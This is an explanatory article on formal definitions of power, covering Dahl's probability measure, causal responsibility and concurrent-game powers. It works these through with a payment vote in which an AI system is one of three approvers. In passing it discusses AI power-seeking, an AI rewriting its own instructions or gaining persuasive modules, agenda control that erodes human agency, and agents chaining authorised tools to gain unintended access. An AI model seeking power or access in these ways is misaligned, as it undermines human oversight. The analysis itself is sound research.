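# Formal definitions of power as a structured system, and how they apply to AI agents

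## What does a formal definition of power have to settle?

Power, in its broadest sense, is the capacity to cause or prevent effects. Political theorists have argued over the concept since Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, game theorists have measured it in voting bodies since the 1950s, and logicians have built languages for stating what groups of agents can achieve together. A formal definition of power is a rule for determining, from an exact description of a situation, which agents have power, over what, and in some versions how much.

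In AI safety, the word "power" is used in several ways. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) list power-seeking as an instrumental goal (something an agent wants for the sake of its other goals), the sudden or gradual disempowerment of humans, and the balance of power between people and AI systems. They add that power, as the ability to pursue diverse goals, is essential to wellbeing.

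Much of this debate uses a loose working definition of power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows Joseph Carlsmith in using "power" for roughly whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives", such as money. This definition is adequate for some arguments but not for others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the claim that instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power, and quotes Carlsmith's remark that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". If power is useful by definition, part of the claim is true by stipulation. The part that could still be false is that money, hardware or a seat on a committee amounts to power in a given setting.

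The loose definition also gives no way to measure how much power a company has given an AI system by letting it vote on the company's payments. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human decision-making.

### Power to and power over

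Definitions of power follow two traditions, one concerned with an agent's power to bring about outcomes and the other with one agent's power over another. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, finds both in Hobbes. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes described power as an agent's means to obtain some future good, but eleven years earlier he had described it as the excess of one person's power above another's. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote the classic modern definition of power over others in 1957.

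Abizadeh sides with the first. He defines an agent's social power as a capacity, within some social structure, to bring about outcomes with the help of certain agents and despite the resistance of certain others. Either group may be empty. He thinks people reduce all power to power over because they confuse it with power despite resistance. *Power to and power over* (2012) is more conciliatory, arguing that the two phrases describe different aspects of the same social facts.

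A formal model can keep both without deciding which is basic, if its outcomes are detailed enough. If an outcome's description includes what each agent does and gets, power over another agent is the ability to affect that agent's part of it. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, divide influence this way. When a procedure hands out objects to people, they call a person's influence over which object she receives her freedom, and her influence over what the others receive her power over them.

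The philosopher Pablo Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, offers a definition with four variables that is wide enough for both traditions. Given circumstances C, agent A has power over subject S, with regard to an outcome O, to the extent that A "can voluntarily determine whether S exists or behaves" so as to produce O. S may be another agent, a thing, or A itself, so the definition covers power over people, technology, and willpower. A may be a single person, several people acting in concert, or a collective body. For example, a worker who is weak alone may bargain strongly through a union. The phrase "to the extent that" allows for degrees of power, since two competitors may both be able to win while one is more likely to. The word "voluntarily" excludes water's power to dissolve sugar and a person's displacement of water by falling into a pond.

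Gilabert arrived at this definition by criticising the philosopher Rainer Forst, who holds that power works only by shaping the reasons on which others think and act. But a dictator's threat of prison persuades only someone who believes that the dictator can lock people up, and that ability is already a power, though it involves no persuasion. Gilabert wants a broad definition because a narrow one settles by stipulation questions that evidence and debate should decide. Because his definition is so broad, it doesn't include a method for calculating the extent to which A can determine O. It does establish what a formal account must specify, and the formal accounts differ mostly in how they interpret "can determine".

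### Having, using and being allowed

Power in this sense is a capacity, so an agent may have it and never use it. An approver who always votes yes still has whatever power the rules give them to block a payment. An agent can also get what it wants without having power, so power can't be inferred from success. Basteck and Lojkine mention the slave of a benevolent master, and the citizen without a vote whose preferences happen to match the majority's. Both may be well satisfied, but neither has any say in the outcome. The voting theorists Felsenthal and Machover, whom they discuss, distinguish "who can get what" from "who does get what".

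Theorists disagree about what to hold fixed when testing such a capacity. Braham and Holler argued that power is an ability to affect outcomes and therefore depends only on the rules of the game, whatever the players want. Basteck and Lojkine instead hold the other players' actual preferences fixed, vary only the agent's, and collect the resulting outcomes. An approver whose two colleagues will not change their minds can therefore have considerable power under the first definition and none under the second. Both are legitimate, but they measure different things, and a definition that leaves the choice open will give unstable results.

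Ability also differs from permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "ability" for powers that relate an agent to an action, so speaking French is an ability and understanding it is not. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for what an agent can physically bring about in its environment. It contrasts this with institutional power, which a social or legal framework confers and which lets its holder change institutional facts by acting, such as who owns a thing or who owes what to whom. Institutional power is distinct from permission because it makes an act count as something, as when a signature counts as a sale, whereas permission only makes the act allowable.

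Their running example involves an owner who leaves goods with a broker and gives the broker a contractual power to sell them. If the broker goes bankrupt before selling, the power lapses in their simplified version of the law, but the broker can still physically sell the goods and so has ability without power. If the broker instead sells the goods, the power to sell them lasts until someone terminates the contract, so the broker has power without ability. Marino and colleagues connect ability without power to the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. They warn that agents with authorised tools may chain together the effects of those tools and gain access that the designers never intended. A definition that treated ability and authority as the same thing could not describe such a case.

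### What a formal model contains

The formal accounts start from models with similar parts. These include a set of agents, N = {1, …, n}, a set of states, S, and a set of available actions, Aᵢ, for each agent i. Each state describes the relevant situation at one moment. The agents' choices form a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and a transition rule gives the next state. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) writes the rule as a function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agents take joint action a. If every state and joint action leads to one next state with probability 1, the model is deterministic. A coalition is any set of agents considered as acting together, including a set of one.

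*Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) gives an example in which two robots control a warehouse gate, and the states are "open" and "closed". The senior robot can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision; the junior robot can only command it to open or close. If the senior robot delegates and delegation works, the next state depends on what the junior robot commands at the same moment, so the transition rule must take their joint action as its input.

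The usual versions of such models make an assumption that is easy to overlook, which is that agents' options are independent. Any action open to one coalition can be combined with any action open to another coalition that shares no members with it. Two robots would violate this assumption if each could take the last place at a charging point but both could not. Chen and colleagues study models with and without the assumption.

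A formal definition of power also has to represent permission separately. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* assigns agents to roles and gives each role a set of permissible tasks, separately from the transition rule. The model therefore distinguishes what an agent's role allows from what would happen if the agent acted, a distinction needed to represent the broker's predicament.

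### Four accounts and the scheme of a power system

Given a model of this kind, there are four main ways to spell out "can determine":

- The counterfactual account equates power with the difference between what happens if the agent acts and what would have happened otherwise.
- The action-based account equates it with what some available action of an agent or coalition guarantees, whatever the others do.
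- The outcome-based account measures the range or value of the outcomes that an agent can attain.
- The influence-based account measures how strongly states, or other agents' conduct or rewards, depend on an agent's choices.

These are rivals, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Gilabert notes that theorists often add to a definition of power the condition that the outcome would not have occurred without the exercise of power. But A may get B to produce an outcome that B would otherwise have produced at C's prompting. If we compare only the final outcomes, A counts as having no power here, even though A did bring the outcome about. Gilabert's solution is to describe the outcome in more detail, since it would not have come about in exactly the same way without A. Whether this saves the condition or makes it trivial depends on how much detail about the route one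 counts as part of the outcome.

In their basic forms, all four accounts take the distribution of options as an input. Another family of proposals describes that distribution and the ways it can change. Social theory has a similar division, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* draws between action-theoretical conceptions, centred on individuals who act, and systemic ones, on which social systems give agents unequal capacities and so structure what they can do. On the formal side, a power system is a description of a set of agents and components that states who holds which powers over which of them, and how those powers can change. The name is a descriptive label for several separate proposals; no single established formalism bears it, and it has nothing to do with electricity grids. Reduced to essentials, the scheme has four parts:

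- N, a set of agents.
- K, a set of components, where a component is any part of the system that can change separately: a voting rule, a permission, a software module, a goal.
- R, a record with entries of the form (C, k, φ), each of which means that coalition C can change component k when condition φ holds.
- U, an update rule that takes the current record and a change x made by a coalition C, and gives the next record, R′ = U(R, C, x).

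U allows some agents to hold second-order powers, which are powers to create, remove or change powers, whether their own or another agent's. Without U the scheme would be little more than an access list. *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2014) offers a close precedent, a logic built on a record of which agent controls which true-or-false variable and on transfers that change the record. Published models fill the four slots differently, some with relations among agents and others with roles or parts of a system. A definition must also settle whether "can" in R means ability, which keeps the bankrupt broker in the record, or institutional power, which takes the broker out. A description of an organisation that includes AI agents will often need a record for each meaning.

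### The payment example and four tests

One small case can run through all of these accounts. A company releases a payment if at least two of three approvers vote yes. The approvers are a director (D), an auditor (A) and an AI system (M). Each votes once, yes or no, at the same time as the others and without seeing their votes, and nobody can abstain. Write v = 1 for a yes and v = 0 for a no. The payment then goes out exactly when

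v_D + v_A + v_M ≥ 2.

The agents are N = {D, A, M}. The state is "pending" before the vote and either "released" or "refused" after it. The components include the three votes, the threshold of two, the list of approvers, and the software and instructions that produce the AI system's vote. In the basic version, each approver controls its own vote and nobody can change anything else.

Four complications of the case serve as tests for any account of power. Joint control is present from the start, because release takes two votes and so the power to release belongs to combinations of approvers. Moon and Boudreaux make such combinations the unit of measurement. They track how decisive coalitions (sets of agents that can settle a decision) are distributed, how small they can be, and who is in them. A separate score for each approver may be useful, but an account has to explain how the score is derived,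 and the score should not hide the fact that an auditor and an AI system can act together.

A definition of power also has to account for how other agents respond. Suppose the auditor sees the AI system's vote before casting her own, and has come to distrust the system, so that a yes from it makes her more likely to vote no. The system's vote then affects the payment partly through her reaction, and a definition that holds her vote fixed will get that effect wrong. Basteck and Lojkine say their own framework still needs to be extended to cover how other players adapt their strategies. *POWER*, a measure of an agent's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, began with one agent in its environment, and the post *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* set out to extend it to several interacting agents.

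An account that describes only the vote on today's payment leaves out how the current arrangement arose and how it might change. The director might gain the right to lower the threshold, or the company might let the AI system choose which payments reach the approvers. Moon and Boudreaux treat this second change, agenda control, as a way for humans to lose agency even if they keep their votes. Van der Hoek and colleagues object to fixed distributions of power because organisations transfer control all the time, partly to avoid bottlenecks. Gilabert's list of fifteen questions to ask about any power includes how its circumstances arose, how they might change, and how much power agents have to change them.

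The hardest complication arises when the agent can change itself. Suppose the AI system can rewrite the instructions that produce its vote, or install a module that makes it better at persuading the auditor. Gilabert's definition allows for power over oneself, but in his examples, self-discipline and willpower, the person who makes a resolution is clearly the one who carries it out. Software that alters itself can also change its goals, and it is then unclear whether the definition should measure the system's voluntary control before or after the change. A formal model that fixes an agent's actions and goals at the outset cannot address this question. An account passes this test only if it still determines whose control to measure when the agent can change which actions it can take and which goals it has.

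## Is power the difference an agent makes?

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". He based this on a comparison between a man on a street corner who tells himself that he commands all drivers to keep to the right, which they do, and a policeman who orders drivers to turn at a junction where most would have gone straight ahead. Only the policeman has power over the drivers, because they would have kept right without the first man's command.

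He broke this idea into four parts. The base of A's power consists of the resources A can draw on, such as an American president's veto and patronage. The means are what A does with those resources, such as promising someone a judgeship. The scope is the set of B's responses that A can affect, such as whether the Senate passes a bill. The amount is a difference between two probabilities. If w is an act of A's and x is a response of B's, then

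M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ = P(x | A does w) and p₂ = P(x | A does not do w).

Suppose a student has a 0.01 chance of reading a book over the holidays. If his teacher politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 0.01, M = 0. If the teacher threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 0.99, M = 0.98. M reaches its maximum of 1 when B always does x after A's act and never does it otherwise. M is negative when A's act makes x less likely, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead. Dahl added that A's act must come before B's response and that the two must be connected. A does not have to intend the effect.

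### Why powers of different scope resist comparison

Dahl wanted M mainly to rank people by power, but he found that it could do so only within narrow limits. Two people's power may differ in scope, in the number of people affected, and in the change of probability. Only probability has a natural scale. Dahl could get ten students to attend a Friday examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought no one could say who had more power, because no valid formula combines the three quantities.

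Scope is difficult to compare even on its own. One father can get his son to bathe and brush his teeth, while his neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. If one scope is larger only when it contains everything in the other and something more, most pairs can't be ranked. If we instead count responses within some broad category, the answer depends on the category. Dahl concluded that "power comparable" has to remain an undefined term, which researchers specify to suit the purpose of their study. Lukes and Haglund (2005) go further in *Power and Luck*, arguing that an agent's overall power depends on how significant its outcomes are, and that judging significance means judging people's interests, which is partly a moral matter.

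This limits what a single power score for an AI system could mean. Its power over payments and its power over hiring can each have a value of M, but adding them assumes an exchange rate between payments and hires.

### The payment vote

Applying M to the payment example stretches Dahl's definition, since he confined power to relations among people. Here the agent is an AI system and the response is the release of a payment. The arithmetic carries over, though. Suppose the director and the auditor each vote yes or no with equal chance, independently of one another. If the AI system votes yes, the payment goes out unless both of them vote no, which gives a probability of 3/4. If the system votes no, the payment goes out only if both vote yes, which gives 1/4. So

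M = 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.

This equals the chance that the other two disagree, the only case in which the system's vote decides the outcome. It is also the system's score on a standard index of voting power.

M depends heavily on how the other voters vote, even when the rules stay the same. If each of them independently votes yes nine times in ten, M falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and if both always vote yes, M is 0. M also depends on how their votes are correlated. If the director and the auditor each vote yes half the time, M is 0 when they always vote alike and 1 when they always disagree.

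M also reflects reactions if the probabilities include them. Suppose the distrustful auditor votes yes with probability 0.6 after seeing the AI system vote no and 0.3 after seeing it vote yes. The system's power over her vote is then −0.3. If the director is still equally likely to vote yes or no, the payment goes out with probability 0.65 when the system votes yes and 0.30 when it votes no, so the system's power over the payment is 0.35. Holding the auditor's probability fixed at any value would have given 1/2, because the director is equally likely to vote either way.

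However, conditional probabilities can also reflect correlation without influence. Dahl met this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators using their recorded votes from 1946 to 1954. A senator who takes no position beforehand, guesses what the majority will do and votes with it will rank near the top. Dahl called such a senator a chameleon and remarked that the Senate has power over him. An AI approver trained to predict its human colleagues' votes could be a chameleon too. If the director and the auditor always agree and the system always predicts their votes correctly, the payment goes out whenever the system votes yes and never when it votes no. The formula then gives M = 1, even though changing the system's vote would not affect whether the payment goes out.

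Dahl attributed this to a shortage of data. Researchers who could observe what senators did before the vote would classify the chameleon as doing nothing. He deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of causation. Later work on causation provides a way to distinguish seeing an agent act from making it act differently, which his formula lacks.

### Causation when no single vote matters

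*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. The definition starts from a model made of variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and the equations determine the values of endogenous variables. In the payment example, the three votes and the release are endogenous variables, and the two-out-of-three rule is the equation for the release. An intervention sets one variable directly and leaves the other equations as they are. Changing the copying system's vote this way leaves the two human votes in place, so the payment's outcome does not change and the chameleon's apparent power disappears.

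Interventions alone don't solve the problem of overdetermination, in which an outcome has more causes than it needs. Under the but-for test, the traditional legal test of causation, an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. If all three approvers vote yes, removing any one vote would not have stopped the payment, so no vote counts as a cause, even though the three approvers released the payment together.

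The Halpern–Pearl definition looks for dependence under some contingency, that is, in a situation that may differ from the actual one. In the version that Halpern presents first, X = x is a cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: The endogenous variables divide into a set Z, which includes X and the path from X to φ, and a set W of everything else. For some setting w of W, (a) changing X makes φ false, and (b) with X at its actual value, φ stays true when any of the variables in W take their values from w and any of those in Z return to their actual values.
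- AC3: No smaller part of X = x would satisfy the other two conditions.

In a 3–0 vote, the AI system's yes vote is a cause of the payment's release. Suppose W contains the auditor's vote, and set that vote to no. If the system also votes no, only the director's yes remains and the company refuses the payment, which satisfies (a). If the system votes yes, there are two yes votes and the company releases the payment, which satisfies (b). By the same reasoning, the other two votes are also causes.

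Condition (b) deals with preemption, in which one potential cause produces the effect before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. The definition correctly rules out Billy's throw as a cause only if the model has a variable for whether his rock hits. Similarly, suppose the approvers vote in turn and the payment is sent on the second yes. If the AI system votes third, its yes comes after the payment and is not a cause of it. A model that includes only the three votes and the final result would not capture this.

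Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the definition into a number. If X = x is a cause of φ, its degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before φ depends directly on X. If it is not a cause, the degree is 0. A candidate who wins 11–0 owes each voter a degree of 1/6, since five others would have to switch before one vote became critical. In a 6–5 win each supporter has degree 1. For the payment, the degrees are as follows:

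| Vote | Degree for each yes-voter | Degree for a no-voter |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 1/2 | – |
| 2–1 | 1 | 0 |

These numbers measure responsibility for an event, not standing power. In a 2–1 vote, the approver who voted no has degree 0 for the release, but has the same rights as the other two and might be decisive in a later vote. An approver who has not yet voted has no degree of responsibility at all. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, whereas a power consists largely of what the agent could do instead.

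Averaging over possible situations brings the measure closer to a power, but not all the way. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the responsibility an agent should expect its act to have, given its beliefs beforehand. If the AI system thinks its colleagues equally likely to vote either way, its yes has an expected degree of

¼ × ½ + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 5/8.

This exceeds M by 1/8, which comes from the unanimous votes in which its yes is a cause but makes no difference. But blame depends on what an agent believes. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. They know that only one rifle holds live bullets, but not which one. Each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10, although nine of them could not have killed anyone. A mistaken belief may excuse an agent without changing what the agent's rifle can do.

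### Power without making a difference

In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025), Abizadeh argues directly against Dahl with a case of overdetermination. Three assassins together push a car over a cliff with the victim in the boot. Any two could have moved it, but none could have done so alone, so no single push is necessary or sufficient, as in a 3–0 payment vote. Abizadeh applies a test from the legal scholar Richard Wright: a condition can be a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Each push is a necessary element of two of the three sufficient pairs, so each assassin is a partial cause and has, before the event, some power to kill together with others.

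The argument defeats the view that an agent exercises power only when its action is decisive. It is less effective against M, which compares probabilities before the votes are known and is 1/2 for each approver when each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no. Dahl and Abizadeh still disagree about an approver whose two colleagues are certain to vote yes. M is then 0, but on Abizadeh's view the approver shares in the power to release. Which answer is more useful depends on the purpose of the inquiry. A company that wants to stop a payment would gain nothing by persuading that approver alone, but all three approvers bear some responsibility if the payment turns out to be fraudulent.

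Abizadeh then separates power from causation. In one example, many people want a man dead before sunrise, and none can tell whether he is asleep or already dead. One assassin will shoot him at three in the morning whatever happens, but another kills him at half past two. The later shot doesn't cause his death, but it does ensure that he will be dead by sunrise, and Abizadeh counts this as an exercise of power. The same holds for a farmer who would have switched on a rainmaking machine had the day stayed dry.

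Abizadeh's most contested claim is that power need not work through intentional action. In his example, a mafia godfather's henchmen guess what he wants and do it without being told. In one variant, the godfather is bedridden and can no longer punish anyone, but they still serve him out of habit. Abizadeh calls this elicitory power, because the godfather elicits outcomes without acting to produce them. When it comes from the agent's place in a social structure, Abizadeh calls it structural power. In the payment example, junior staff might hold back invoices they expect the director to dislike, without her knowing the invoices exist. Her vote would then be only part of her power over payments. Elicitory power works through an agent's preferences, so whether an AI system could have it depends partly on whether the system has preferences in the relevant sense.

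### Power or luck?

The political theorist Brian Barry objected to this kind of claim. As Lukes and Haglund explain, he defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. An agent has more power if it would be decisive against a wider range of opposing preferences. If Mexico's interests happen to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but no more powerful. Keith Dowding extended the idea to "systematic luck", the luck of people whose position in society regularly brings them what they want without effort. He gave capitalists as an example. He proposed that we can tell luck from power when someone challenges people's interests, because those who are merely lucky cannot respond.

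Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists can constrain politicians simply by carrying on their normal business, because governments depend on their investment to win elections. They also doubt that "systematic luck" explains anything, because luck suggests accident, while capitalists' advantages come from institutions that people built and that differ between, say, Scandinavia and other capitalist countries.

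Abizadeh replies more formally, distinguishing power from benefit by whether outcomes would vary with the agent's preferences. A neighbour who happens to splash water on your plants benefits you, but you have no power over the watering if she would have splashed it whatever you wanted. A lifelong supply of clean water gives you no structural power either, since the pipes would still carry water if you preferred kombucha. The godfather does have power by this test, because his henchmen would act differently if he wanted something else.

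Abizadeh's own example of a small capitalist who cannot move his business shows a weakness in the test. The government keeps taxes low because hundreds of mobile capitalists would otherwise leave. If economic conditions changed so that their businesses needed an educated workforce, all the capitalists, including him, would prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes. Taxes therefore vary with his preferences, so Abizadeh credits him with structural power, even though his preferences don't cause taxes to change.

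Now suppose that the small capitalist alone comes to want higher taxes, perhaps from civic feeling. The tax rate would not change. His preferences matched the outcome because the same economic conditions shaped both, much as the chameleon's vote matches the Senate's. A similar intervention on the godfather's wishes would change what the henchmen do. Barry's objection therefore seems right about the capitalist and wrong about the godfather. Abizadeh suspects that people whose power rests solely on sharing others' preferences are not proper targets of resentment, though he still counts what they have as power.

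### Choosing a baseline

Every version of the counterfactual account compares what happens with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the answer. For Dahl's M, the baseline is the case in which A does not perform the act. In his study of the Senate, a senator could work for a bill, work against it, or do nothing. This gave two measures: the difference between working for the bill and doing nothing, and the difference between doing nothing and working against it. Dahl added the two measures, and the "doing nothing" term cancelled out. He could therefore use roll-call records, which never showed a senator doing nothing.

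The payment example has no "doing nothing" either, since nobody can abstain. Someone has to stipulate what would happen without the AI system's vote. With the other two approvers voting at even odds, four stipulations give these results:

| Without the AI system's vote | Chance of release | Difference made by its yes | Difference made by its no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A no counts in its place | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
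| Two approvers remain and both must agree | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A coin toss replaces it | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two approvers remain and one yes is enough | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last two columns always add up to 1/2, so comparing a yes directly with a no avoids the problem. This comparison measures what the system can do with its vote, but a company may want to know what difference installing the system made. Installing it made no difference if the company would otherwise have bought a rival product that voted identically.

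Omissions raise the same difficulty. A hospital doctor forgets to treat his patient, who stays ill. The other 99 doctors didn't treat the patient either, and on a simple counterfactual test they all count as causes. Lukes and Haglund insist that failing to act can show power, as when the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. They propose judging such failures against a "baseline of expectation", on which the agent could feasibly have acted and could be held responsible for not acting.

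Halpern describes a formal counterpart, developed with Christopher Hitchcock, that ranks situations by how normal they are and allows only contingencies at least as normal as what actually happened. The 99 other doctors then no longer count as causes, because doctors do not normally treat patients assigned to someone else. But the ranking can also undo the earlier result about the 3–0 vote. Showing that a vote was a cause requires a situation in which the company refuses the payment, which takes at least two noes. If unanimous approval is the norm at this company and the ranking puts every situation with two or more noes below it, none of the three votes counts as a cause any more. Halpern acknowledges the worry that a modeller can reject any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking. He answers that frequency, moral judgement and agreed convention all constrain what counts as normal. Moral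 judgement and convention are themselves norms, so a baseline chosen in this way brings value judgements into the definition of power.

Gatlen Culp found related limits while extending Dahl's measure to more than two possible acts and to several controllers in a set of online notes. Culp describes the notes as exploratory and partly abandoned, and warns that their proofs may be incomplete or incorrect, so they are useful mainly for the problems Culp identifies. Dahl's scheme loses information when one response becomes the means to another, and it offers no principled way to compare scopes across domains. It also doesn't specify which actions to count or whom to treat as the controller. If an AI system can rewrite the instructions behind its vote, "A does not do w" could mean that it votes no or that it votes as the old instructions would have directed, and the two interpretations can give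 different values of M.

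## Is power what an agent can guarantee by acting?

Unlike the counterfactual account, the action-based account doesn't require anyone to choose a baseline. It defines power as what an agent can guarantee by taking an available action, whatever the other agents do, so nobody has to estimate how those agents are likely to act.

### Guarantees in a concurrent game

The usual setting is a concurrent game, in which all agents choose simultaneously and their joint choice determines the next state. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) gives the standard definition. The definition takes the agents, states, moves and transition rule of the general model and adds a record of which statements, such as "the payment has gone out", are true in each state. In the payment example, each of the three approvers has two moves in the pending state, so there are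 2³ = 8 combinations. Four lead to "released" and four to "refused".

Let O(a_C) be the set of states that can come next when coalition C takes the joint action a_C and the other agents do anything open to them. A set of states X can then be a power of C in two ways:

- X is an alpha power of C if O(a_C) ⊆ X for some joint action a_C available to C. The action guarantees that the next state lies in X.
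- X is an actual power of C if O(a_C) = X for some such action. The action guarantees X, and every state in X remains possible.

An agent has an alpha power to produce an outcome only if one of its actions produces that outcome whatever the other agents do. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin at the same time, heads or tails up. The first player has a match for either choice the second might make, but neither heads nor tails matches both, so the first player has no alpha power to produce a match.

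For the payment, the powers are as follows:

| Coalition | Alpha powers | Actual powers |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | {released, refused} | {released, refused} |
| Two approvers | {released}, {refused}, {released, refused} | {released}, {refused}, {released, refused} |
| All three | {released}, {refused}, {released, refused} | {released}, {refused} |

Alone, the AI system can guarantee only that the payment will be either released or refused, which is a trivial power. With either colleague, it can guarantee release if both vote yes, or refusal if both vote no. The two can also split their votes and leave the decision to the third approver. All three together cannot leave the result open, because nobody else is left to decide it. They still have {released, refused} as an alpha power, since an action that guarantees release also guarantees "released or refused".

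### A delegation that does nothing

This last feature of alpha powers can hide a fault in a system, as Chen and colleagues show with two versions of their warehouse gate. In both versions, the senior robot's own commands always work. When the senior robot delegates, the junior robot decides in one version, but the gate always closes in the other.

| Coalition | Alpha powers, both versions | Actual powers, delegation works | Actual powers, delegation fails |
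|---|---|---|---|
| Senior robot | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed} |
| Junior robot | {open, closed} | {open, closed} | {open, closed} |
| Both robots | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed} | {open}, {closed} |

The alpha powers are the same in both versions. Only the senior robot's actual powers differ, because it can leave both outcomes open only if delegation works. Anyone who knows the actual powers can work out the alpha powers by adding every set that contains one of them, but the reverse is impossible.

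The junior robot's own row never changes, even though the fault makes its commands useless. Dahl's measure M does change. If the senior robot picks each of its three actions with equal probability, a junior command to open rather than close raises the chance of an open gate from 1/3 to 2/3 when delegation works, so M = 1/3. When delegation fails, M falls to 0. If the senior robot were an AI system and the junior one a human supervisor, an inspector with a table of powers would have to check the system's actual powers to find out whether it could hand over a decision, because the human's powers would look the same either way.

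Some requirements are about what an action leaves possible. Chen and colleagues discuss Socially Friendly Coalition Logic, which can express that a coalition can guarantee a goal while leaving the other agents able to bring about each of several further results. This can't be stated in terms of alpha powers alone.

### Which distributions of power are possible?

Every game produces a table of powers like those above. A representation theorem answers the reverse question, namely which tables some game could produce. Marc Pauly proved the best-known theorem of this kind, for alpha powers. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, sets out the conditions that a table has to meet:

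- No coalition can guarantee the impossible.
- Every coalition can guarantee that some state or other will follow.
- A coalition that can guarantee X can guarantee any larger set containing X.
- If one coalition can guarantee X and another, with no members in common, can guarantee Y, together they can guarantee that both hold.
- All agents acting together can avoid anything that isn't inevitable.

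These conditions can expose a contradiction in a written policy. Suppose a company decides that the AI system alone can release any payment, and that the director and the auditor together can refuse any payment. By the fourth condition, the three of them could guarantee that a payment was both released and refused, which the first condition forbids. No software could implement this policy, so whatever the company builds will remove one of the two powers, perhaps by letting whoever acts first decide.

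A theorem of this kind also lets logicians drop the names and details of actions from a model and work with powers directly, when only powers matter to the question. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes have extended the approach to actual powers and to more general games. They relax independence of agents and two other standard assumptions. One is that agents always have an available action, which fails when a game of rock-paper-scissors has ended. The other is determinism, which fails when someone tilts a table with a vase on it and the vase may or may not fall. Keeping or dropping each of the three assumptions gives eight classes of games.

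Their three papers differ in how many agents and which powers they cover. The shortest, which supplied the gate example above, treats actual powers for two agents in all eight classes. The fuller version, *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026), adds alpha powers and includes a counterexample showing that the two-agent conditions for actual powers are not enough for three agents. With three approvers, the director and auditor form a pair that overlaps with the pair formed by the auditor and AI system, and both pairs' powers must come from one consistent set of votes. Two agents can't form coalitions that overlap in this way.

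*Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) extends the results to any finite number of agents. For the four classes that don't assume independence, it states conditions on the powers themselves, or on lists that give one power to each coalition. For actual powers in the four classes that do assume independence, it gives only a more abstract characterisation, which adds labels standing for complete sets of choices. The payment vote assumes independence, so only the abstract characterisation applies to its actual powers. This doesn't affect the payment vote's table, which follows directly from the voting rule, but it matters when someone starts with a proposed list of actual powers and wants to know whether any procedure could produce it.

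### Full inability

An agent that can't guarantee an outcome may still be able to guarantee its opposite. Wang therefore classifies a coalition's position on any statement φ by two tests, whether it can guarantee φ and whether it can guarantee not-φ:

| | Can guarantee not-φ | Cannot guarantee not-φ |
|---|---|---|
| Can guarantee φ | Full control | Positive determination |
| Cannot guarantee φ | Adverse determination | Full inability |

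If a board requires unanimity, each member has adverse determination over a motion, because one member can block it but can't pass it alone. If any of several monitors can trigger an emergency shutdown, each has positive determination, because one monitor can cause a shutdown but can't prevent the others from causing one. In matching pennies, each player alone has full inability over whether the coins match, but the two together have full control.

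Changing the threshold in the payment example moves a single approver through three of the four categories. The last column gives the approver's M when the other two are equally likely to vote yes or no.

| Yes votes needed | One approver's position on release | Two approvers' position on release | One approver's M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive determination | Positive determination | 1/4 |
| 2 | Full inability | Full control | 1/2 |
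| 3 | Adverse determination | Adverse determination | 1/4 |

The two accounts rank these arrangements differently. M is highest at a threshold of two, where the approver can guarantee nothing alone. At a threshold of one, the AI system could release any payment by itself, but M is only 1/4 because the others would release three payments in four without it. A company worried about one compromised approver sending out a fraudulent payment should look at what an approver can guarantee alone. M is more useful for estimating how often the AI system's vote will decide ordinary payments.

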